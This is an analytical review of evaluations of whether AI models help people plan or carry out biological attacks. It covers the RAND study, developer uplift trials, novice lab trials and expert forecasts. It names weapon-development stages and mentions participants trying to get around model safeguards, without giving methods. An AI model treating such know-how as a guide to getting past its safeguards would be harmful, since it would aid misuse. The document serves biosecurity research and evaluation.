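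The study's main finding was that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. The idea comes from an experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved the quality of their work by more than 40% on tasks within its abilities but made them less likely to answer correctly on a task beyond its abilities. (RAND's report gives the drop as 19 percent, but MIT Sloan gives it as 19 percentage points.) An AI model can make people worse at a task that is too hard for it, which would fit the slightly lower scores in RAND's study.

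"Beyond the frontier" is still a stronger claim than the scores can support. Teams with a model did not do significantly worse than the others, and the data are also compatible with a modest benefit. Mouton and colleagues admitted that they had not measured how far beyond the frontier the task lay. The next generation of models might manage it, or it might be too complex for any language model ever to manage. These possibilities have very different implications for policy, and the study doesn't show which is more likely. Later in the report, the researchers wrote more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". In comments quoted by DailyAI, Mouton similarly said that future models might close the knowledge gap even though current ones could not.

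RAND's publicity was less cautious. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a RAND newsletter item, said that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". It also suggested that they did not increase the operational risk, though it mentioned the need for further research. Walsh objected to similar wording in the report's press release because the researchers had studied only the writing of plans. The difference mattered once lobbyists and officials began to cite the study.

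RAND has since published a very different assessment. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and that safety assessments had put too much weight on tacit knowledge. They based this on their own conversations with the models, whose technical guidance they found accurate. This was not an uplift study, so it does not overturn the 2024 result, but it makes that result risky to apply to models even a year newer.

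Mouton and colleagues also proposed improving the experiment by using more teams and models and by scoring the parts of a plan separately, since two plans could both get a 4 for biology for different reasons. They also proposed giving every team the same background information, because the teams had made different assumptions about what the attackers could achieve, and some had settled for lesser aims. Amazon researchers later adopted some of these ideas in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their graders scored each stage of a plan separately and did not know which group had written it. One group of participants wrote a plan without a model on the first day and revised it with one on the second. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation that was a problem in the RAND study. But nobody in the Amazon study revised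 a plan without a model, so an improvement on the second day could come partly from having more time.

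## Early trials by AI developers

RAND's teams used only models that could refuse to help them. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, within weeks of RAND's report, described a trial in which some participants had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. The trial had 100 participants and was, as far as the company knew, the largest of its kind. People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average than people with only the internet, but no difference was statistically significant after a correction that critics called a mistake. Anthropic and Meta also ran trials in 2024 and published much less about them.

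### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use only the internet and the other 25 to use GPT-4 as well. The students were older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Neither group closely resembled the untrained people described in the warnings of 2023.

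Gryphon Scientific, which had also worked on RAND's study, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing the agent), formulation and release. The tasks concerned different agents and processes so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants worked alone and answered all five in writing, in random order, during a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant finished in about three hours, and only two people failed to finish.

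The experts worked at a secure site without their phones, and those in the GPT-4 arm used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version, and about 10% of their conversations with it contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts' conversations. Some students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools. Because the groups differed in both expertise and model, either could explain a larger gain for the experts.

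A virologist from Gryphon scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert and an automated grader checked the scores. Accuracy measured whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness whether it included the details needed to carry them out. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI cautioned that completeness might have been higher partly because language models produce long answers, while people searching the web don't write down everything they find.

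Innovation scores were low in every arm, and people with GPT-4 did not find the tasks easier or finish them faster. But each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial doesn't test OpenAI's earlier claim that GPT-4 had saved its red teamers hours.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The press repeated the phrase, and Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called the result good news, "sort of". But the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 were best estimates, so the true effect could have been larger. To justify "at most", OpenAI would have needed the upper end of a confidence interval. Walsh objected that the same sentence referred to accuracy in "biological threat creation", although participants had only looked up information and written it down.

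OpenAI thought that the version of its model without refusals might well help experts get information about biological threats. It suggested that using this version, along with a larger sample and different tasks, could explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. It also found more dangerous material online than it expected, including troubleshooting tips. Since biological terrorism is still rare, OpenAI thought that limited laboratory access and expertise were more likely than a lack of information to hold attackers back. If so much material is online, participants with only the internet may already have had most of what a chatbot could provide, and even a very good chatbot might add little on a written test.

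### The dispute over the correction

Someone who runs many statistical tests will eventually get a significant result by luck. Suppose a model has no effect and a researcher tests it on five unrelated tasks, using the usual threshold of 0.05 each time. The chance that at least one test comes out significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be 0.01 or lower. This brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%, but the researcher will also miss more real effects. For example, a real improvement on one task with a p-value of 0.02 would no longer count as significant.

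OpenAI tested five measures on each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which made 50 tests. If it corrected for all 50 together, the significance threshold fell to 0.001. No difference was statistically significant after correction. In a footnote, however, OpenAI acknowledged that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It is unclear from the footnote whether this applied to the experts, the students or both.

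Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the real result was in the footnote. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for studies that try many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious question from the outset, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single test of that question needs no correction. Marcus thought that the error was probably due to inexperience, and that it had led OpenAI to underreport a risk. He wanted a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

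Marcus also looked at how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level that OpenAI had chosen as a cause for concern. On all five tasks, more experts reached it with GPT-4 than without. Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. The comparison overstates the evidence, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the more able ones happened to be in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to do better on all five.

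The most striking of these results was in formulation, where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus was shocked that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned this fourfold difference. It is weak evidence by itself, because if five experts were going to score that high with or without GPT-4, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

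Marcus was right that correcting for dozens of tests is a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 helps overall. That correction suits the narrower question of which task or measure shows an effect. But his alternative assumes that OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure before it saw the data. OpenAI listed accuracy first among its five measures but did not report choosing it as the main one. Testing the total for each measure in each group would require ten tests and a significance threshold of 0.005, and the footnote gives no p-value to compare with that threshold.

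OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement. When the model group does better, such a test typically gives half the p-value of the more common two-sided test, so a one-sided result of 0.04 would be 0.08 on a two-sided test. If the footnote also relies on a one-sided test, the uncorrected result may be only borderline. It would be fair to call the trial suggestive but inconclusive evidence of a small benefit to experts on written tasks.

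Walsh reported the objection to the correction but was also concerned about the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, because OpenAI reasoned that someone who fails at a basic step cannot succeed at the rest. Walsh pointed out that a person who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing useful. The rule could hide a model's help with later steps, or exaggerate its help if it supplied a single early step that others had missed.

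Walsh argued that people will suspect a conflict of interest when a company pays for a study of its own model, but that non-profits and universities often can't get access to special versions like the one OpenAI gave its experts. The outside firm in this trial was not entirely separate either, since Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon co-authored the study.

OpenAI had itself argued against relying on statistical significance. It wanted the trial to work as a "tripwire", a warning that a model needs more testing. A false alarm would lead to extra tests and perhaps a delayed release, which could do far less harm than missing a danger and releasing a model that helps someone carry out an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues later took the same position, and it is a good reason not to use the Bonferroni correction.

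A larger trial would have made both kinds of error less likely. OpenAI conceded that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. It had kept the number down partly to save money and partly for safety, because every repetition of such a trial teaches another group of people about biological weapons. OpenAI also did not know how many points on its scale would amount to a dangerous increase, and a larger trial would not have solved that problem.

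### Anthropic's and Meta's trials

Anthropic's trial, unlike OpenAI's, tested the model both with and without safeguards. Participants answered harmful biological questions using Google alone or one of the two versions of Claude 3, according to the *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). People who used the version without safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than those who used only Google. People who used the version with safeguards did no better than the Google-only group on either measure.

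Anthropic had decided to investigate more closely if the accuracy of people below expert level increased by more than 25%. The result was below this threshold, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, the number of participants or a significance test. It also did not say whether the 25% was relative or in percentage points.

Anthropic suspected that it had not brought out Claude 3's full abilities, since the model did worse than its predecessor on some automated tests of biological design. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that Anthropic estimated a 30% chance that the model would cross at least one warning threshold within three months as techniques improved.

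The Anthropic result suggests that safeguards help explain why the early trials differed. The gains were largest for OpenAI's experts and one of Anthropic's groups, whose models did not refuse. RAND's teams and Anthropic's other group used models with safeguards and showed no gain. OpenAI's students, whose model also had safeguards, gained less than the experts. Some of the null results may therefore be due to safeguards rather than to the models lacking useful knowledge. However, the trials differed in many other ways, and Anthropic, the only one of the three to compare versions with and without safeguards, published no figures.

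Meta's trial was the least suited to its purpose, which was to inform a decision about releasing Llama 3's weights, an irreversible step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet, and the others also had Llama 3.

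Meta gave its teams a better-equipped model than OpenAI did. Llama 3 could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant, preloaded scientific papers. Specialists scored the four stages of each plan, from acquiring the agent to delivering it, on qualities such as scientific accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection. Like RAND's adjudicators, they revised their scores after considering one another's judgements.

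Meta found no significant uplift, either in the combined results or in separate analyses of the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon. The separate analyses add little reassurance, because each had fewer teams than the whole trial and was even less likely to detect an effect. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making attacks with these weapons more likely. Another trial in the same paper found no significant uplift in cyberattacks.

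Before the trial, Meta checked that its sample would give enough statistical power. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not report the effect size Meta assumed, the number of teams, or any scores or confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether the trial would have detected a doubling of the teams' scores. Meta also did not report whether the teams used a version that refused dangerous requests. This is a serious omission for an open-weight model, since users can remove the safeguards cheaply, as Gopal and colleagues had shown.

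Meta published even less about Llama 4 in 2025. An extract from the model card, in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, mentions an "additional focus" on whether the model is helpful with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by a non-profit concerned with AI risks, noted that Meta reported tests designed by experts but gave no details or quantitative results. The institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial by Anthropic and none by Meta or OpenAI. Both companies had published trials in 2024, so the list presumably covers only their newer models.

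Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret. OpenAI withheld its tasks and scoring guides to avoid giving attackers a list of what they need to know. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* accepts that this concern may explain some of the secrecy around such tests but doubts that it explains all of it. The concern doesn't justify withholding the number of participants or the width of a confidence interval, which wouldn't help an attacker.

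### GPT-4o and the release of o1-preview

OpenAI ran a second trial in 2024, on GPT-4o. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a research version that did not refuse. This design could have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards, which the first trial had mixed. But OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) devotes one paragraph to the trial and gives the results only in a chart, without discussing their size or statistical significance.

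Planned Obsolescence gives approximate figures read off the chart. Novices passed 20% to 30% of the time with only the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o, while experts with only the internet passed 30% to 50% of the time. If these readings are right, the model roughly doubled the novices' pass rate and brought them at least level with experts without it, a much larger gain than in the GPT-4 trial. OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-4o as low risk in this area. The trial still tested written answers, and its precision is hard to judge without the number of participants, but it means that not all of the developers' 2024 trials found little or no help.

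OpenAI already planned to test more than written answers. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced that it would work with the company to test GPT-4o in a real laboratory, using harmless materials and standard procedures. Participants would be able to use the model's vision and voice features as they worked.

That September, before the laboratory test was ready, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In its *o1 system card*, OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Six biologists who used it for a week all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, though there was no control group. OpenAI said the model did not create the same danger from non-experts, because making a biological weapon takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the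 models cannot replace".

This judgement affected whether OpenAI could release the model. Under the company's own rules, a model that enabled people with only basic training to create such a threat would be high risk, and OpenAI could not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. To assess laboratory skills, OpenAI used three sets of multiple-choice questions. The o1-preview scores below come from a near-final version without safeguards. The expert scores on the first and third tests come from FutureHouse, the organisation that wrote those tests, as reported by Planned Obsolescence.

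| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in laboratory protocols | 57% | 75% | about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 67% | 69% | not reported at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios: planning work with DNA | 39% | 39% | about 60% |

Planned Obsolescence argued that these tests could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and o1-preview clearly failed them. A model that can't answer easy questions about laboratory work probably can't coach a beginner, but one that answers them well may still be unable to.

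The final version of o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, slightly above experts who could use Google, though OpenAI did not make that comparison. Outsiders could not tell whether its 69% on the tacit-knowledge test was good or bad. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) later reported that, on a test with the same description, the consensus of a group of experts scored 80% and a single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. If the questions and scoring had not changed, o1-preview had done better than most individual experts.

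Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between o1-preview and the experts, and even there o1-preview scored above the 20% expected from guessing. The experts had used DNA software that o1-preview lacked, but having it might not have closed the gap. When the US AI Safety Institute gave several models such software, it found no clear effect on their cloning scores. FutureHouse had written the questions to test whether models could assist professional biologists, so they may be harder than anything a novice would need to ask.

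Planned Obsolescence objected that OpenAI had claimed to know that o1-preview could not help novices in a laboratory when its tests left the question open. It did not conclude that the model was dangerous. The critique is persuasive because none of the three tests involved a novice or a laboratory. OpenAI may still have been right, but its best argument was that laboratory work is generally difficult, which critics of the 2023 warnings had also emphasised. Only a hands-on trial could show how much a chatbot reduced that difficulty. The small pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, whose participants were Los Alamos employees, did not appear until December 2025.

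## Laboratory trials with novices

OpenAI's written tests had left open whether a chatbot could help a beginner do laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since tested this with ten people and Active Site with 153, both using harmless materials. In both trials, people with AI models did somewhat better on most measures but were not significantly more likely to complete the whole procedure. Hong and colleagues knew of few other public studies of hands-on work, and described them as very small, short or both.

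### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a common three-day procedure to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. The other five could use the internet but not AI.

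Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. A final chemical test detected the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group.

With groups this small, even five successes against two would not have been statistically significant. Specialists also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, which probably narrowed any difference between the groups.

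In early sessions, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. Most found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Switching to o1 and its "deep research" mode seemed to solve this "red-button problem", though some participants then complained that reading the long answers slowed the work down.

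This experience convinced the Los Alamos team that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power or use formal hypothesis tests. People differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, they argued, and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to divide a procedure into segments that each person can attempt even after failing the previous one. Researchers would record the mistakes in every segment and treat observers' notes as a main result.

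They still thought larger studies were better, because these capture more of the ways people use a model. Their rule of thumb for study size depends on the attacker's persistence. Someone with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% chance of success per attempt matters. They therefore suggested at least 100 people in the group with the model, which would give about a 63% chance of seeing even one such success.

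The team was right that a success rate alone cannot show where a model helped people or misled them. But variation between people is a reason to use random assignment and statistical tests, which are designed to account for it. The team also assumed that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies, but OpenAI had needed one to decide whether it could release o1-preview.

### The Active Site trial

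Active Site's trial was much larger and followed the conventions of a medical trial. In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, one of the trial's co-authors said that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the trial's funders and had a seat on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues reported that funders had no authority over the design.

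The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, 81% of them undergraduates, and paid them by the hour. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting (measuring very small amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. The tasks stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production) as the main outcome.

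Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which methods and equipment to use and pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but Active Site did not allow them to ask anyone for help or to study between sessions.

The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, all without safety classifiers. At the start these included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended.

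Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who assessed their work did not. Everyone submitted samples under a secret code, and two couriers not involved in the assessment collected them and mixed the groups' samples together. Hong and colleagues also registered their analysis plan before they learned who had used AI. These precautions make it unlikely that the assessors' expectations influenced the scores, as they could have in RAND's study.

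Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, but the main analysis included them. Four people in the internet-only group admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

### Success at the five tasks

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
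| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and the interval for this result is wide enough that the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. According to METR, the result surprised most of the specialists and superforecasters who had tried to predict it.

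The clearest sign of help was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, against 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). This would normally count as significant, but Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests for all the trial's main comparisons, as they had chosen to do in advance, and a two-sided test would roughly double this p-value to 0.05. They also made no correction for multiple tests, on the grounds that each task is a distinct skill. Attendance may also depend on how well the work is going, so leaving out people who stopped coming loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

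People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with a 95% interval of one to eleven days. The averages count people who never succeeded as taking the full length of the trial, so the six-day difference partly reflects the higher success rate among people with models. People with models also typically needed fewer attempts, three rather than four in cell culture and five rather than eight in micropipetting.

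Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, counting the start of a task as its first step. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each step except the last one in cloning, or 21 of the 22. (Active Site's own summary of the trial gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. A benefit is therefore likely, but for any single task there is still a fair chance that there was none.

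Each task also had a milestone, a partial success that people could reach without finishing. On this measure, the AI group did better than the other group in three of the four later tasks and almost exactly as well in virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original amount, because the supplies they had given participants made the original unrealistic. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

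### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62), came from an analysis they had not preregistered. Their statistical model uses the result for each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill.

The pooled analysis estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing the core tasks (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), while the raw ratio was 0.79. They differ because the raw ratio depends on nine people, while the pooled estimate also draws on the tasks in which the AI group did better. The analysis estimated an 85.5% probability that AI increased success on a typical task.

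The estimate of 1.42 is weaker evidence than a registered result would have been, because researchers have more freedom to reach a positive answer when they choose an analysis after the planned one has proved uninformative. But Hong and colleagues tried three other versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates. In its summary, Active Site interprets the evidence as giving "some confidence" that there was no large effect and showing signs of a modest one.

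### How people used the models

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They used the chatbots more than any single website and made fewer internet searches than the other group. But at the end of the trial, people in both groups named YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any individual model.

Between the second and the eighth week, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attributed the first group's loss of confidence to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work.

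Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this analysis, and neither were those who uploaded more images. Participants chose how much to use the models, so these results do not rule out that better use would have helped. If those who were struggling asked the most questions, heavy use could appear unhelpful even when the answers were good.

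Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success better. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Prior biology experience made no detectable difference, though everyone in the trial had very little of it. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models helped one kind of participant more than another, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

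METR gives reasons why the trial may understate what the models could do for more practised users. People may take months to learn how to get good results from a new model, and developers may take as long to build tools around it. Four new frontier models also came out during the trial, and Active Site gave participants two of them, but only for part of it. METR also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials understate or overstate real-world effects.

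### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet access to o3 and similar models did little to help beginners in a laboratory.

One possible explanation is that some laboratory skills depend on tacit knowledge. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, suggests that people still learn skills such as sterile technique better from a demonstration than from text. The popularity of YouTube fits this explanation, as does the failure of most people in both groups of the Active Site trial. The commentary compares that trial with one published the same month, in which chatbots greatly improved novices' scores on computer-based biology tests, and concludes that "cognitive bottlenecks" to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than physical ones.

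The results for individual tasks fit the tacit-knowledge explanation less well. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected, and it was the task where AI showed the clearest sign of helping. Yet cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which should have made it hard for beginners to do and for a chatbot to teach. Cloning includes more work that can be done on a computer, but the group with AI did slightly worse at it than the group without.

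Hong and colleagues had already noticed part of the reason in the chat transcripts. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with access to models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

### What the transcripts showed

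SecureBio and RAND later examined these mistakes in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which used conversations, laboratory notebooks and other records to reconstruct what the 77 people with models had done in the cloning task. Before any hands-on assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. These choices require no manual skill, so a good chatbot should be able to help with them.

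In the original data, 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials seemed to have requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (about 21%) completed the task. This would suggest that the others failed because they lacked laboratory skill.

But many of the 56 had requested the correct pieces of DNA along with others. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 had a wrong combination in their last attempt, including the four whom the trial had already recorded as wrong. Another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. The other 29 had plans that could have worked.

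| What happened in the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Requested materials, but the final plan could not have worked | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate the original data implied. Rodriguez and colleagues treated this as an upper estimate of how often novices with a sound plan can do the hands-on part. People who chose the right DNA may also have been more capable in the laboratory, and those who chose wrongly might have failed even with the right DNA. The researchers concluded that the models' mistakes may explain part of the low uplift.

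The figures support that conclusion, but they don't rule out a lack of hands-on skill as an obstacle. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed or ran out of time. Wrong advice cannot be the main reason cloning was difficult, because only 14 of the 76 people without models succeeded. The reanalysis is more useful for explaining why the models gave no advantage, since people who trusted bad advice could lose whatever time the chatbot had saved them.

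It also casts doubt on one of the 22 steps in the original analysis. Hong and colleagues counted participants as having requested the correct materials even if they also requested several wrong ones. Anyone could pass this step by requesting many materials, so the AI group's higher pass rate is weak evidence of better understanding.

### Would newer models give better advice?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts. The newer models also handled badly written prompts much better than the older ones, which matters because beginners often don't know what information to include in a question. The researchers suggested that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift.

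In the RAND report *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' recent gains on biology benchmarks were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risk. Many of the easier test questions no longer distinguish between models.

But planning a whole experiment is harder than getting right the choices that a 2025 model got wrong, and Hong and colleagues had made their cloning task simpler than ordinary laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) requires a complete and workable plan. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored only 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the time on the protocol-development part. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 problems in that part, it solved 36 at least once.

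A beginner probably could not pick out the one good plan among ten, though a specialist might be able to. According to *BenchBench-Cloning*, the model's failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. Most were nearly correct plans with errors that an experienced biologist would catch in a routine check, so the model's plans still need expert review. A novice working alone has no one to review them, although a model that learned to check its own plans could partly make up for that.

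Beginners have to interpret failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting results as well as plan the work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks of this kind in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, and argued that tests built around images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Interpreting such results often takes experience, so a model that did it well would be supplying what people usually count as tacit knowledge. Better scores would still not show that a beginner could describe the problem accurately or carry out the remedy.

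### How hard are laboratory skills to learn?

SecureBio has also disputed that a lack of tacit knowledge is a dependable barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use the term for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a procedure reliably or recognise common faults takes weeks to months, and learning to troubleshoot new kinds of failure takes years.

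They argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic skills, so treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

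These numbers show that the skills are common, but most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The Active Site trial is a better test of what people can learn alone, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. Without AI or a teacher, 78% of participants mastered micropipetting and 55% succeeded at cell culture within eight weeks. Yet only 6.6% completed all three core tasks, even though Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials. Learning the separate skills was evidently much easier than completing a sequence of tasks that depended on them.

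Brent and McKelvey's earlier case against relying on tacit knowledge rested on 2024 models giving accurate technical guidance, but Rodriguez and colleagues found newer models making frequent and serious mistakes in the trial's transcripts. Both findings could be correct, because Brent and McKelvey were experts asking their own questions and the participants were beginners who didn't always know what to ask. If so, novices in 2025 were held back partly by their difficulty in getting good answers from the models, and this obstacle would shrink if models became better at handling poor questions. The tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much this difficulty mattered.

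The two SecureBio publications are not independent of each other, or entirely independent of the trial. Nelly Mak worked on both publications and had commented on a draft of the trial's paper, and other SecureBio staff had helped with the trial. The researchers therefore understood the data well, but a small group of people produced much of the evidence on both sides.

A future trial could help separate the explanations by giving a third group of novices a correct written procedure and no chatbot. Failures in that group could not be due to bad advice. The 29 people with workable plans are the closest substitute in the existing data, but they were not a random sample of the participants.

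Automation could make the dispute less important. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for trials in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and a commercial laboratory or trained staff carry it out. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments on DNA. Users need much less practical skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could use such a system for dangerous work.

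## Was expert judgement inflated? Forecasts compared with results

Active Site's result surprised most of the people who tried to predict it. This is the best evidence for the simplest explanation of the gap, that specialists expected too much of chatbots. Expert judgement was inflated if experts made definite predictions about how much AI would help, the results fell short of those predictions, and the trials measured what the experts were predicting.

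The trials of 2024 can't support this argument, because there seem to be no recorded forecasts of what RAND or OpenAI would find.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, has since run two studies in which experts gave numerical forecasts. AI matched leading virologists on a written test much sooner than the experts predicted, but beginners with AI did worse in a laboratory than they predicted.

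### A test that AI passed years early

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Of the experts, 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a news item on Wish Pittsburgh. It covered thirteen capabilities that language models might develop, including matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

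SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety created this test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot complex laboratory work with viruses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for a newer AI model, virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The version described in the report has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

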